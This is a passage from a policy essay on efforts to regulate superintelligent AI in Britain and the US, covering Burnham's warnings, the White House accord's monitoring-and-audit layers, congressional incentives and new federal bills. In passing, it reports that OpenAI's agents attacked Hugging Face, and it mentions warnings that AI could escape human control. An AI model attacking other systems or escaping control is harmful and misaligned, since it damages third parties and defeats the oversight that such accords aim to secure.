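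A supporter of the campaign could point out that signatories can still influence a government that is late in keeping its promise. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), which calls for a ban on superintelligence, blames the delay on "competing priorities". If that is correct, ministers may accept the case for regulation but not prioritise it over other bills, and more signatures from backbenchers might change that.

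The prime minister, Andy Burnham, did change the tone. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI could escape human control. He plans to seek an international "Manchester compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before Burnham took over, so it may deserve some credit for this. But he cited the view of the government's AI Security Institute and recent progress towards AI that improves itself, not how many of his colleagues were worried.

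### Popular rules and a voluntary accord in Washington

In September 2026, AI safety standards had strong public support in the United States, but no federal law required them. On 23 and 24 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. Both bills went to committee. Five days later, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

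Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

1. They monitor what their models can do, and prevent the models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An external auditor assesses it independently.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

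These are close to measures that large majorities support in polls, except that no law enforces them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so it is an attempt to create a norm among companies. Such a norm requires companies to expect one another to comply, and public deadlines may help create that expectation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord has no common testing method or government-appointed auditor. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and its competitors might never find out.

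Congress may not have gone further on AI risk partly because its members misjudge public opinion, but nobody has measured whether they do. Other factors could also explain it, even if members judge public opinion correctly.

Salience is the simplest reason a policymaker might not support a popular measure. A senator can know how popular safety audits are and still lose votes by supporting them, if opponents care more about the issue than supporters do. In a hypothetical example, 80% of her voters want audits and 20% oppose them. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, she gains 1.6% of the electorate by backing audits and loses 2%. Lobbying makes this worse if a well-funded political committee can persuade more opponents to care, or threatens to spend against her.

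Party leaders also decide which bills get a vote. An executive order from the Trump administration had already ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, so a Republican who wanted licensing would have had to oppose her own president. The norm here is party loyalty, and breaking it can carry a real penalty. Leaders also protect their own authority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would have taken work from their committees.

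Competition with China can deter both legislators and voters from supporting a popular law, no matter how many of the legislators' colleagues support it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti proposes combining an American ban with agreements that prevent other countries from building superintelligence. This addresses the concern about competition only if other governments agree and inspectors can verify compliance.

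State legislatures offer a rough comparison with Congress. California, New York and Illinois have all passed AI safety laws, and the California State Senate describes Illinois's law as the first to require third-party safety auditors. Legislators in these states faced much the same national opinion as Congress did, but they didn't answer to Trump's party leadership and weren't responsible for policy towards China. This suggests that leadership and China account for some of the difference between these states and Congress. The evidence is weak because Democrats control all three states and their voters may care more about AI safety than others do.

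#### What became acceptable after the election

By early December, members of Congress were proposing much stricter rules. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three bills that would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strongest, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable". More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, so legislators who worry about AI can now easily see that others in Congress do too.

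The bills could have come from changes in what legislators believed about the risk or about their chances of re-election, rather than from a change in what their colleagues considered respectable. Democrats had just won an election in which many voters said AI mattered to them, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a few months earlier. Either event could have changed those beliefs. The SAFE AI Act also had only one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

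Her name could be used in a proper test. Sponsors of a bill routinely write to colleagues to ask for their support, and the copies sent to a random half of the House could mention the existing Republican sponsors. The test would compare how many members of each group then sponsored the bill, which is public and easy to count. With about 217 members in each group, it could reliably detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who sponsored, but it would probably miss a much smaller one. Members would also see the list of sponsors elsewhere or hear about it from colleagues, as Coppock suspected of the legislators in New Mexico.
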